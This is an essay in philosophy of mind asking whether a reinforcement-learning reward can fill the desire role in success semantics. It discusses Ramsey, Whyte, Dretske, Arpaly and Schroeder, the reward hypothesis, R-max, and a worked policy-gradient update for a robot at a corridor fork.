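# Can a training reward serve as the desire that fixes what an AI system believes?

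## How success semantics uses desires, and what a training reward is

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what gives a belief its content. It tries to explain, for example, why a certain brain state is a belief that the corner shop is a bakery and not a belief that it is a bank. On this theory, a belief and a desire together cause actions, and the belief's content is the condition under which those actions would satisfy the desire. If a person wants bread, the brain state causes them to go to the corner shop, and going there satisfies their desire if the shop is a bakery.

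Success semantics needs desires before it can assign content to beliefs. This is seldom a problem with people and animals, since hungry creatures clearly want food. It is harder with artificial systems. Many of them learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and uses it to change the system. The reward is an obvious candidate for the system's desire, but it usually stops when training stops, and the trained system need not represent or pursue it.

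### Ramsey's chicken

The idea goes back to a passage by Frank Ramsey in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar now leaves them alone. One can say that the chicken believes they are poisonous and mean only that it avoids eating them. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is tied to poison in particular because the actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". If the caterpillars are poisonous, the chicken avoids an illness by leaving them alone, and if they are harmless, it misses a meal. In general, any actions that are useful exactly when *p* is true might count as a belief that *p*, and the belief is true when the actions are useful.

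Ramsey did not explain "useful", and an action is useful only relative to somebody's interests. To a farmer who breeds caterpillars for silk, the chicken's avoidance of the caterpillars is useful if they are silkworms, whether or not they are poisonous. Ramsey's example works because the reader assumes that the relevant interest is the chicken's interest in staying well.

Ramsey also limited his proposal, giving a different account of the beliefs that people express in words or other symbols, which he thought were the proper subject for logic. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, likewise defends the approach only for the simple states that immediately guide action. Other writers, especially Jamie Whyte, extended it to every belief. Ramsey's limited proposal easily covers a machine with one internal state that turns its wheels, but it doesn't easily cover a language model, because everything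 a language model does is produce text.

### Two linked principles

Whyte (1990) replaced usefulness in Ramsey's account with the fulfilment of desires. A desire's satisfaction condition is what must happen for the desire to be fulfilled. An action's success condition is what must be true of the world for the action to fulfil the desire behind it. Whyte's first principle is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and desire would together cause fulfils that desire. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) gives the example of someone who wants exactly one desk in the room and is in a state that, together with this desire, leads them to turn down a friend's offer of a desk. Turning it down fulfils the desire if there is already a desk in the room, so the state is a belief that there is one.

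People rarely act on one belief at a time, which is why the word "any" in the principle matters. To buy bread at the corner, I need to believe that the shop is a bakery, that it is open, that I have enough money, and so on, and the trip succeeds only if all of this is true. Shojaeenejad follows Whyte in separating the beliefs by varying the desire. Suppose I instead want to learn a bread recipe and ring a friend who works at the shop. Success now depends on my friend's expertise rather than on my money or the opening hours, but it still requires that the shop is a bakery, and this is the one condition the two cases share. Nanay compares the procedure to solving simultaneous equations, with each action supplying one equation. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, likewise hold that the results of action change with the desire, while the truth condition stays constant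 whatever the goal.

Critics object that true beliefs do not guarantee success. A person may have only true beliefs about where the cookies are and still fail to get them, because the cupboard is locked and they never considered that it might be. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so the locked cupboard makes one of their beliefs false. Nanay finds this reply hopeless, because acting requires only that one *not* believe there is an obstacle, which is less than believing that there is none. And if we define the extra belief as whatever must be added to the other beliefs to guarantee success, the principle becomes true by definition. Shojaeenejad prefers to weaken the principle, borrowing from Nanay the idea that a true belief raises the probability of success. This seems better, and the change matters little here, since a probability of success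 is still the probability of satisfying some desire.

Whyte's second principle defines a desire's satisfaction condition in terms of true beliefs. The condition is whatever is guaranteed to result from the actions the desire causes, if the beliefs behind those actions are true. For example, the desire for exactly one desk is the state that leads to the room having exactly one desk when the agent's beliefs about desks are true.

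### Why the pair goes round in a circle

Finding what a belief is about now requires knowing the satisfaction conditions of desires, and finding those requires knowing the truth conditions of beliefs. This circularity is a problem because many assignments of contents fit both principles. On one reading, the chicken wants to avoid poison and believes that the caterpillars are poisonous. On another, it wants to go hungry and believes that they are nourishing. Both readings fit, because in each case leaving the caterpillars alone satisfies the desire if the belief is true. Watching the chicken do other things helps less than one might hope. It eats corn, for example, but the second reading can explain this by saying that it believes corn to be worthless as food.

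Philosophers have a standard way to handle terms that depend on each other like this. They replace the terms with variables and assert that there are states standing in the relations the theory describes. The result is called a "Ramsey sentence", after the same Ramsey. Shojaeenejad tries this on the two principles and finds that too little of their content remains. The sentence means only that there are two kinds of state, and that together they produce behaviour that gives states of the second kind a property F when states of the first kind have a property T. Nothing in it makes T truth and F fulfilment, so it would be just as true if we called the beliefs desires and the desires beliefs.

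Dokic and Engel deny that an independent account of desires' satisfaction conditions is possible. Shojaeenejad reports that they consider the resulting circle harmless as long as there is good independent evidence for attributing either the beliefs or the desires, but objects that this turns a theory of what content *is* into a rule of thumb for ascribing it. Such evidence is also harder to get for machines. An interpreter of people can draw on a shared biology and on what they say they want, but the evidence about what a trained network wants, if it wants anything, is in dispute.

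Whyte's own solution, published in 1991, was to let a few desires get their content "in some other way", roughly from what makes the desire go away while reinforcing the behaviour that brought this about. Those desires give content to the beliefs that act with them, and the beliefs then give content to further desires. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, argues that this process stops after one step. The first principle mentions *any* desire with which a belief could combine, so knowing the satisfaction condition of one desire is enough to determine the belief's content only if the belief can combine with no other desire. In that case, the belief can't give content to any further desire.

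Chandler's objection is serious for creatures with many desires. A machine with a single goal would escape it, because one satisfaction condition would be enough for the first principle. But such a machine would also lack the variety of desires that distinguished the bakery from its opening hours. The content of its beliefs would depend entirely on whatever filled the desire role, which is to supply the satisfaction condition used to work out what the beliefs are about.

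### What a training reward is

Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, the learning system receives a *state*, which is a description of its situation, such as a camera image, and produces an *action*. It then receives the next state and a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how likely each action is in each state.

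Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains reinforcement learning by contrasting it with supervised learning. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained by supervision, assigned each picture to one of 1,000 categories, received the correct label, and adjusted its parameters to make that label more likely next time. A reinforcement learner never receives the correct answer, only a score. Its outputs also affect its later inputs. For example, a robot that turns left will see what is on the left. An action that brings no reward now can therefore be a good choice if it leads to a place where reward is plentiful.

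For this reason the quantity that training aims to increase is cumulative reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

Here $R_1$ is the next reward, $R_2$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward to expect from a given state or action. This lets a step that earns no reward itself get credit for the reward that follows.

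The reward does its work when the training program updates the parameters. In the simplest version of one common family of methods, the program lets the policy act, adds up the reward that followed, and then changes the parameters $\theta$ like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, the symbol $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which to nudge the parameters so as to make that action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. If $G$ is large and positive, the action becomes a good deal more likely in that state. If $G$ is negative, the action becomes less likely. (Practical versions compare $G$ with an average, so that only better-than-usual outcomes strengthen an action.)

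In this formula, the reward multiplies the change to the parameters. The policy takes $s$ as input and outputs $a$, and the reward need not be among its inputs. When engineers deploy the system, they usually stop running the update, so the parameters stay fixed. The model still maps states to actions as before, but engineers no longer supply a reward because nothing would use it.

Practitioners nevertheless describe the reward as the agent's goal, and Butlin gives a reason to take talk of agents and goals seriously. Reinforcement learning, unlike AlexNet's training, can produce outputs *because* they contribute to later success, which is what it means to behave instrumentally. But practitioners tend to use "agent" for the policy and the update procedure together. Only the policy remains after deployment, so an argument that the whole learning system has reward as its goal does not automatically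 apply to the policy alone.

### How language models get their rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This stage uses no reward, and it gives the model most of its ability with language. Reinforcement learning comes later, and its terms can easily be applied to language models. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for such training, defines each token as an action, the text so far as the state, and the next state as that text with the new token added.

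The scores come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a separate network, the reward model, on those preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes. They then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers have found biases in reward models, so an answer that scores high may not be one that people would prefer. The other source is an automatic check. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the reward as 1 if the model's answer matches and 0 otherwise, and a set of tests can score code in a similar way. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) presents the second method as the first with a verification function in place of the reward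 model, and training still pushes up the expected score.

The score is often only part of what training pushes up. The objective in *DéjàQ* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the 0-or-1 reward for answer $y$ to problem $x$, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour drifts from that of a reference model, with $\beta$ setting how heavily it counts. A model trained on this objective can give up some reward to stay close to the reference. Anyone who wants to read a desire off the training set-up has to decide whether the penalty belongs to it.

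### A robot at a fork

The difficulty is easier to see in a much simpler machine. A robot comes to a fork in a corridor and turns left when L, an internal state of its network, is active. During training, a scanner logged +1 whenever it read a red tag, and every parcel carried a red tag. The designer wanted parcels delivered and didn't care about tags. The designer removed the scanner after training, and L still makes the robot turn left.

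In reinforcement learning terms, what the robot's sensors pick up at the fork is the state, the turn is the action, the scanner's +1 is the training reward, and the network, including L, is the policy. Training made left turns more likely in the situations where they had led to a +1. Under Whyte's first principle, the content of L is the condition under which turning left would satisfy the robot's desire. But the description so far doesn't specify that desire, and the training record isn't enough to identify it, since tags and parcels always came together.

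There are several candidates for the desire role. Three are the reward itself, the history of past rewards that shaped L, and an internal value state, such as an estimate of future reward. Another is the designer's intention that parcels get delivered. A fifth is the learned goal, which is the outcome the trained robot actually steers towards across varied circumstances. If a language model drives the robot, a sixth is a prompted goal, typed in as text.

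## What makes a state a desire with a particular object

To choose among the candidates for the robot's desire, we need some idea of what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about this. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts the main naturalistic theories by whether they take action, pleasure or reward-based learning to be essential to desire. The theories based on action and learning are more useful here, because the robot clearly acts and was changed by training, while nobody knows whether it feels anything.

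Success semantics also requires an account of what a desire is *for*, because the object of a desire determines its satisfaction condition. A theory could explain why hunger is a desire without settling whether it is a desire for food, the taste of food or a full stomach.

### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. In the simplest version, a creature desires *p* if it tends to act so as to bring about *p*. This version is too broad. A standard counterexample, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is a woman with a stutter who tends to act so as to stutter but doesn't want to.

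The usual fix is to bring in beliefs, so that a creature desires *p* if it tends to do whatever it *believes* is likely to bring about *p*. This has counterexamples too. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves then produce that serve. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on.

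Even if desires aren't dispositions, dispositions are good evidence of what would satisfy them. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, discuss Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. They argue that Millie does want to drink milk, but that only certain kinds of milk would satisfy her desire. This affects the content of the belief she acts on. If she goes to the refrigerator on another day because of this desire, she is guided by a belief that there is drinkable milk inside, not just milk. A short statement of a desire can therefore leave out part of its satisfaction condition, even when the statement is sincere and true.

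The robot turns left whenever L is active. On the simple version of the dispositional theory, it desires everything its turns regularly bring about, including parcels, red tags and wear on its right-hand tyres. The version with beliefs would shorten this list if we knew what the robot believed. But L is the only candidate for a belief, and its content is what we're trying to find. Watching the robot in other corridors might help, which is the idea behind treating the learned goal as the desire.

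### Whyte's basic desires

Whyte's way out of the circle, in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), starts from a few "basic" desires, each of which is for whatever outcome makes it go away while reinforcing the behaviour that led there. Suppose that a craving sends someone to the fridge, where they find chocolate and eat it. The craving stops, and the next time it comes they are more likely to go to the fridge. Chandler writes out the conditions for an outcome G to be what satisfies a desire D:

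1. D leads the agent to do something, A, which brings about G, and G puts an end to D.
2. D's ending in this way makes it more likely that D will lead to A the next time.

Whyte includes the second condition because many things end a desire without satisfying it. A glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. Bertrand Russell's 1921 proposal, that a desire's object is whatever extinguishes it, would wrongly count the sour milk and the failure as what was desired. Whyte can exclude the sour milk because drinking it doesn't encourage people to drink it again the next time they are hungry.

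Some desires can't be basic. A person who wants to be cremated will be dead when it happens, so the cremation can't extinguish the desire or reinforce any behaviour. Whyte uses his second principle for these desires.

Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, doubts that either the extinction of a desire or the reinforcement of behaviour is a good guide to whether the desire has been satisfied. Eating salted peanuts satisfies a desire for them but makes people want more, and people sometimes stop wanting grapes because they can't reach them. Whyte's combined account can handle the grapes, since giving up on them reinforces nothing, but the peanuts remain a problem. Against reinforcement, Papineau notes that years of buying chocolate at the corner shop have produced no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. Creatures that can reason about means and ends don't need each success to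 strengthen the means they used.

Whyte could reply that his theory doesn't require a new desire to visit the shop, only that the craving for chocolate become more likely to cause the trip. But even this may not happen in someone who already knows where the chocolate is, because they have nothing left to learn. Papineau prefers to say that a desire's object is the result that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. This is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories that say a state's content depends on what the state was selected or trained to do.

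### Unnoticed cherries and imitation cherries

Whyte himself raised two problems for the basic account, both of which involve someone who wants cherries.

In one case, a woman wants to have cherries, and a friend slips some into her handbag while she isn't looking. Her desire is fulfilled, but she doesn't know this, so the desire continues and nothing she did is reinforced. In the other case, she wants to eat genuine cherries, perhaps because she thinks they are healthier, and a seller gives her imitations that taste the same. Her desire goes away, and she is more likely to return to that seller, though she never got what she wanted. Whyte's conditions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a desire to be fulfilled.

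Whyte repaired the account by counting only what happens under "normal conditions", which he defined in terms of perception. The object of a basic desire is the outcome that would *still* end the desire and reinforce the behaviour however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her bag, and imitations would no longer satisfy her. Whyte rejected two more obvious definitions. It would be circular to define normal conditions as those in which a desire ceases and reinforces behaviour just when it is fulfilled. Defining them as the statistically usual conditions would rule out common mistakes, but a person surrounded by imitation cherries could be wrong most of the time.

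Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular too, because we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what they want. Defining better perception as telling more things apart avoids mentioning desires, but it also counts irrelevant improvements. If the woman could distinguish individual subatomic particles, her reactions to them would tell us nothing about her taste for cherries. Only improvements that help her tell cherries from non-cherries are relevant, and we pick these out because we already know what she wants. Sharper senses might also change her desires. Someone who now enjoys most cherries might, with a finer palate, want only those with a particular acidity. Hattiangadi seems to be right that the repair is circular, though the circularity is a little less obvious than the original objection suggests.

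The same problem arises for the robot. Suppose that during training the scanner would have logged +1 for a scrap of red card, just as it did for a red tag. It is then unclear whether the card was an imitation of what the robot wanted or the real thing. A scanner that accepted only tags would be better for one purpose, and one that ignored colour and detected parcels would be better for another, but nothing in the robot makes either purpose its own.

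It also isn't clear that the robot meets the basic conditions. Whyte's account requires a state that sends the robot down the corridor and then stops when the right outcome occurs. The description of the robot includes no such state, and the +1 strengthened the robot's tendency to turn left rather than ending a craving.

### Retreating to sensations

Shojaeenejad tries to rescue Whyte's idea by choosing simpler desires. A desire for genuine chocolate was a poor choice for a basic desire, because whether it goes away depends on whether the person *believes* they have had genuine chocolate. But experiencing a chocolate-like taste is enough to satisfy a desire for that taste, whether or not the person forms any belief about it, so fake chocolate with the right flavour works as well as the real thing. Shojaeenejad calls desires like this "immediate desires". Infants and many animals could have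 them without being able to think about their own experiences.

Immediate desires then fix the contents of a first level of beliefs, these beliefs fix the contents of further desires, and so on until the remaining contents are fixed. This may also answer Chandler's objection that a belief's content depends on every desire it could combine with, since only immediate desires count at the first level. But this approach changes Whyte's first principle, which applied to any desire. We would need some further reason to expect a belief to keep the same content when it combines with desires from higher levels.

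Another problem is that if all of an agent's immediate desires are for its own sensations, its first beliefs are about whatever reliably produces those sensations. If a program gave a brain in a vat the same tastes in response to the same motor commands, features of the program, not cherries, would make the brain's first-level beliefs true or false. An agent has to develop further desires before it can care whether its cherries are real.

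If the scanner is part of the robot, the revised account would make the object of the robot's desire in training an internal reading. L would then mean roughly that something on the left will make the scanner log +1. This content would not involve parcels or distinguish tags from red card. The account at least avoids the question of which improvements to the scanner are relevant. But Shojaeenejad's immediate desires are for experiences, and we have no particular reason to think that a scanner reading is an experience.

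### Dretske's tendency to learn

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) also uses reinforcement to give desires their objects, but doesn't require the desire to go away. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) summarises the view as follows. An animal has an internal state that indicates some condition, such as a light being on. While in this state, it makes a movement that leads to an outcome R. If the animal is built so that getting R tends to link the internal state to the movement, it has a "pure desire" for R. The desire is whatever in the animal makes R reinforcing.

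Dretske's account is meant to explain why behaviour has the pattern it has, which is different from explaining what set it off. When a house gets cold, the falling temperature triggers the thermostat to switch on the heater. The reason it switches on the heater and not the washing machine is that somebody wired it that way. Dretske calls the wiring a "structuring cause" and thinks that reasons explain actions in the same way. A desire for juice explains why the light came to make the animal press a lever. (He gives a related learning condition for beliefs, which bears on what past rewards can do for a model that has stopped learning.)

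Ludwig finds it implausible that when we ask why someone did something, we are asking about their learning history. Even if we became convinced that a person had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain their actions by what they wanted. Ludwig adds that the same belief can lead to very different behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may say nothing, insult you back, hit you or plot your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want. Reinforcement that ties one internal state to one movement can't account for this. Ludwig develops the objection for beliefs but holds that similar criticisms apply to desires.

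Modern training methods somewhat weaken the objection about varied behaviour. An update to a neural network can adjust all of its parameters at once, so reinforcement can change the way many internal states work together, not just strengthen a single link. The case of the newly created person is harder for Dretske to answer.

Training gave the robot only one link, from L to left turns, because left turns led to a +1. The training program was therefore disposed to build links when a +1 followed. On Dretske's account, this disposition is a desire for whatever outcome reinforced the link, but the deployed robot doesn't have the disposition.

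### The reward theory of desire

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder turned this connection between desire and learning into a complete theory of what desires are. In their 2014 book, *In Praise of Desire*, they argue that to have an intrinsic desire for P (a desire for P for its own sake) is "to constitute P as a reward". They use "reward" to mean something that triggers a particular kind of learning. Getting a reward in this sense needn't involve effort or pleasure.

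Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the mechanism. A creature's reward system continually estimates how much reward it is about to get, and then registers how much it has got. The difference is the learning signal:

$$\delta_t = r_t - \hat{r}_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received at time $t$, and $\hat{r}_t$ is the reward the system had predicted for then. A positive signal makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, a novice dancer whose partner smiles after he gets a step right. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive signal, Juan wants the smile, or more likely the approval it expresses.

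The desire for P is a standing feature of how the system is organised, such that representing P *would* contribute to a reward signal. It isn't the burst of signal itself, since people go on wanting things while they are asleep.

One attractive consequence of the theory is that Quinn's radio enthusiast doesn't count as wanting radios on, because a bare disposition to turn them on isn't enough. To separate reward from pleasure, Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, cites a 1991 experiment in which hospitalised heroin users would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. Galen Strawson's imaginary "Weather Watchers", who can't move but hope for sunshine, suggest that a creature could have desires without being able to act on them. Tan concludes that a machine could have desires without consciousness or a body, and argues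 that some reinforcement learning systems with a separate value estimator, known as actor-critic systems, qualify.

The main objection to the theory is that it is far from what most people mean by wanting something. Nobody learns the concept of desire by learning about reward signals. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that desire is a natural kind, like water, whose nature we have to discover. On their view, the brain's reward system underlies the familiar effects of desire on action, feeling and thought.

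Pober accepts this approach but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. Imagine that Marge finds the idea of frog legs disgusting, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers adoring a chocolate bar as a child, buys one with his mouth watering and finds it sickly. On their theory, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along, and Homer seems not to have wanted the chocolate bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the two really wanted something else, such as a certain taste, and were mistaken about it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and Marge came to want frog legs.

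Pober's main argument is that desires cause people to go and get things, but a response to *received* reward comes too late to cause the action that obtained it. Expected reward comes early enough to cause the action. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived. After training, the neurons responded to the light, and the expected juice no longer produced a learning signal. Pober therefore proposes that to desire P is for the reward system to *expect* P to be rewarding.

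Arpaly and Schroeder considered and rejected this option because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but differ in what the agent should do when that content doesn't match the world. If it rains, the agent ought to change the belief, whereas the desire would be a reason to use a weather machine if the agent had one. This seems a fair defence of the claim that desires can represent things.

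However, the reward theory does not help success semantics avoid circularity. On both versions of the theory, a desire gets its object from a representation of P, and Schroeder holds that the same representational capacities give beliefs their contents. The reward theory therefore explains why a state is a desire, but presupposes that some of the agent's states are already about P. We would need another theory to work out what L represents.

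### Why the reinforcer is not the desire

In Whyte's and Dretske's accounts, an outcome that reinforces behaviour gives a desire its object. That doesn't make the outcome the desire. When somebody wants cherries, eating them is the outcome, and the desire is the state that eating them ends. That state must exist beforehand, because it makes the person look for cherries. Similarly, juice reinforces lever-pressing only in an animal with the right tendency to learn from it.

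In machine learning, "reward" can mean the desirable outcome or the number that stands for it. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, explains that in the basic framework the environment passes rewards to the agent, and that the researcher designs them to communicate what the agent should achieve. An animal's environment doesn't supply such a number, so the animal's own brain has to work out how rewarding an apple is. Psychologists' theories of reward can therefore assume that the machinery that makes an outcome rewarding is inside the creature, but this assumption often fails for machines.

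The red tag was an outcome and the +1 was a number that recorded it. Neither was a state of the network that turns the robot's wheels. The closest thing to a desire in Dretske's sense was the training program's disposition to strengthen whatever led to a +1. If we count the program as part of the robot, the robot had this desire until training ended, but the network alone never had it.

### Four tests for the desire role

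Success semantics needs something that can fill the desire role, whichever of these theories is the correct account of desire in general. This gives us four tests for any candidate.

1. It must be a state of the agent. A number in a log or an intention in someone else's head can help to explain how the agent came to be as it is, but success semantics is about what the agent's own states do together. It matters here whether "the agent" means the policy alone or the policy along with the program that trains it.

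2. It must combine with beliefs to cause action. The Weather Watchers may have real desires, but because they never act, success semantics has nothing from which to work out their beliefs. A reward that arrives after an action also fails this test with respect to that action, although it may affect later ones.

3. It must have a satisfaction condition that does not presuppose the contents of beliefs. The dispositional theory fails this test once it mentions what the agent believes. The reward theory fails it too, unless something else explains how the agent represents P. Whyte's and Dretske's accounts do better, but only if reinforcement can pick out a single object without our first deciding what the agent wants.

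4. It must be able to go unsatisfied. If a desire would be satisfied whatever happened, then under Whyte's first principle any belief that combined with it alone would be true whatever the world was like. For example, if the robot simply wanted whatever its left turns brought about, then L could never be mistaken, even with nothing at the end of the corridor.

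## The view that the reward is the agent's desire

The simplest candidate for the robot's desire is the reward itself. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe agents this way in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they write that the agent's goal, informally, is to maximize its total reward over the long run, and that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward". They mean that the agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", not that every agent reaches the maximum, as they explain in a passage that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

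There is a good practical reason to describe the reward as the agent's desire. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. This advice makes sense if the program pursues what the designer rewards rather than what the designer wants.

The view would also suit success semantics. Engineers specify the reward as a formula or a measurement, so we can find out what counts as reward without first knowing what the agent believes. The agent can also fail to get it. Satisfying a desire for reward can't simply mean getting a positive total. A robot learning to escape from a maze is commonly given −1 for every step until it gets out, so even the fastest escape has a negative total. A better definition is that an action satisfies the desire if it leads to at least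 as much reward as any alternative would have. L would then be a belief that turning left will bring at least as much reward as turning right. It would concern parcels and tags only insofar as they make the scanner log +1.

The textbook treats the calculation of reward as part of the agent's environment, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. People also want things outside themselves, such as bread, so this isn't by itself an objection to the view. But the view still requires that the agent have a state directed at reward.

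### What the reward hypothesis shows

Sutton and Barto support their way of speaking with the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. If so, it seems natural to treat a reinforcement learner's reward as its goal.

Researchers have since worked out when the hypothesis is true. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, or between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory:

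- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

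The fifth axiom is about time. Suppose we add the same step to the beginning of two histories. The axiom requires that this multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the added step. The value $u$ of a history then has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is the rest of the history, $r(t)$ is the reward for the first step, and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor. This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

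Some ordinary goals break these axioms. A designer might want the robot to turn left at one fork and right at the next, in either order. A reward based only on the latest step can't express this, because the value of the second turn depends on the first. Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it will choose whichever number brings the total to 1, so its choice depends on the first number. Bowling and colleagues note that both problems go away if the state includes a record of the past.

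In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by a single-number reward based on the latest step. These include certain tasks that involve risk aversion, several separate objectives, or what the agent could do as well as what it does. Abel and colleagues question completeness, the assumption that a person always either prefers one of two options or likes them equally. A person may have no way to rank a walk on the beach against eating breakfast.

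The critics seem to be right that the hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals. But even if it were true, it wouldn't show that reward is the agent's desire, because every goal could have a suitable reward without a system trained on that reward acquiring the goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent that has the preferences from a designer who has them and sends a signal to a separate learner.

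One version of the hypothesis is true but trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, points out that if the goal is to follow a particular policy, we can define a reward of +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for each that doesn't. Every fixed policy, however pointless, therefore maximizes some reward. So we can't infer what a system wants from the fact that we can describe it as a reward maximizer. We need to know whether anything to do with reward helps cause its actions.

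### An agent that looks up its rewards

Some systems represent reward and use it to choose their actions. Butlin discusses one example, the R-max algorithm, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced. An R-max agent keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each action brings. It uses the tables to find the course of action with the highest expected reward over a fixed number of steps. It then acts and corrects the tables based on what happens.

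The name comes from the tables' initial values, which assign the maximum possible reward, $R_{\max}$, to every action. This leads the agent to places it knows little about, where it either does well or learns that its tables were too optimistic. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, the agent comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

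Suppose the robot at the fork used R-max. Its tables record that turning left leads to the loading bay, which brings a reward of 1, and that turning right leads to an empty room, which brings 0. It turns left. If an engineer swaps the two numbers in the reward table, the robot will turn right the next time it plans a route, without further training. The stored rewards and the stored map jointly cause its actions, as desires and beliefs are supposed to.

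This also lets us use Whyte's method of varying the desire. We keep the entry for where a left turn leads and change the rewards. If the loading bay brings a reward, the robot turns left, and if it brings a penalty, the robot turns right. In both cases, the robot chooses well if turning left does lead to the loading bay, so we have reason to think that this is the entry's content. We couldn't make this comparison with the original robot, which had only L.

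The robot's reward table is more like a set of beliefs about where reward is than a list of desires. At first, the table assigns the maximum reward to a room that turns out to be empty. If the table were a list of desires, reaching the room would satisfy one of them, and the robot would lose that desire as soon as it arrived. It is more natural to say that the robot wanted reward all along and was wrong about the room, since R-max changes the table to match the rewards the robot gets. On this reading, the desire for reward is a lasting feature of the agent, namely the procedure that chooses whatever will bring the most reward according to the tables.

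### What one update does to a policy

Many reinforcement learners have no such procedure. Engineers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, and the earlier update rule is one of these. We can apply that rule once to the robot at the fork.

Let the network give each turn a score, called a logit, written $z_{\text{left}}$ and $z_{\text{right}}$. The scores determine the probability of turning left:

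$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{left}}}}{e^{z_{\text{left}}} + e^{z_{\text{right}}}}$$

Both scores start at 0, so the probability is 0.5. The robot happens to turn left, and the scanner logs a reward of 1. The training program subtracts a baseline of 0.5, which represents the average reward so far, and uses a step size of 1. The gradient is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for the score of the turn the robot took and $-0.5$ for the other score. The changes are

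$$\Delta z_{\text{left}} = 1 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 0.5 = +0.25$$

$$\Delta z_{\text{right}} = 1 \times (1 - 0.5) \times (-0.5) = -0.25$$

The probability of turning left is now $e^{0.25}/(e^{0.25} + e^{-0.25})$, or about 0.62.

The reward affects only the size and direction of the change. If we doubled every reward, and so the baseline too, the effect would be the same as doubling the step size. The network never receives the reward as an input. It can't even retain a trace of whether it got one, because a right turn with a reward of 0 would have produced exactly the same update. (The reward minus the baseline would be −0.5, which lowers the score for right by 0.25 and raises the score for left by 0.25.)

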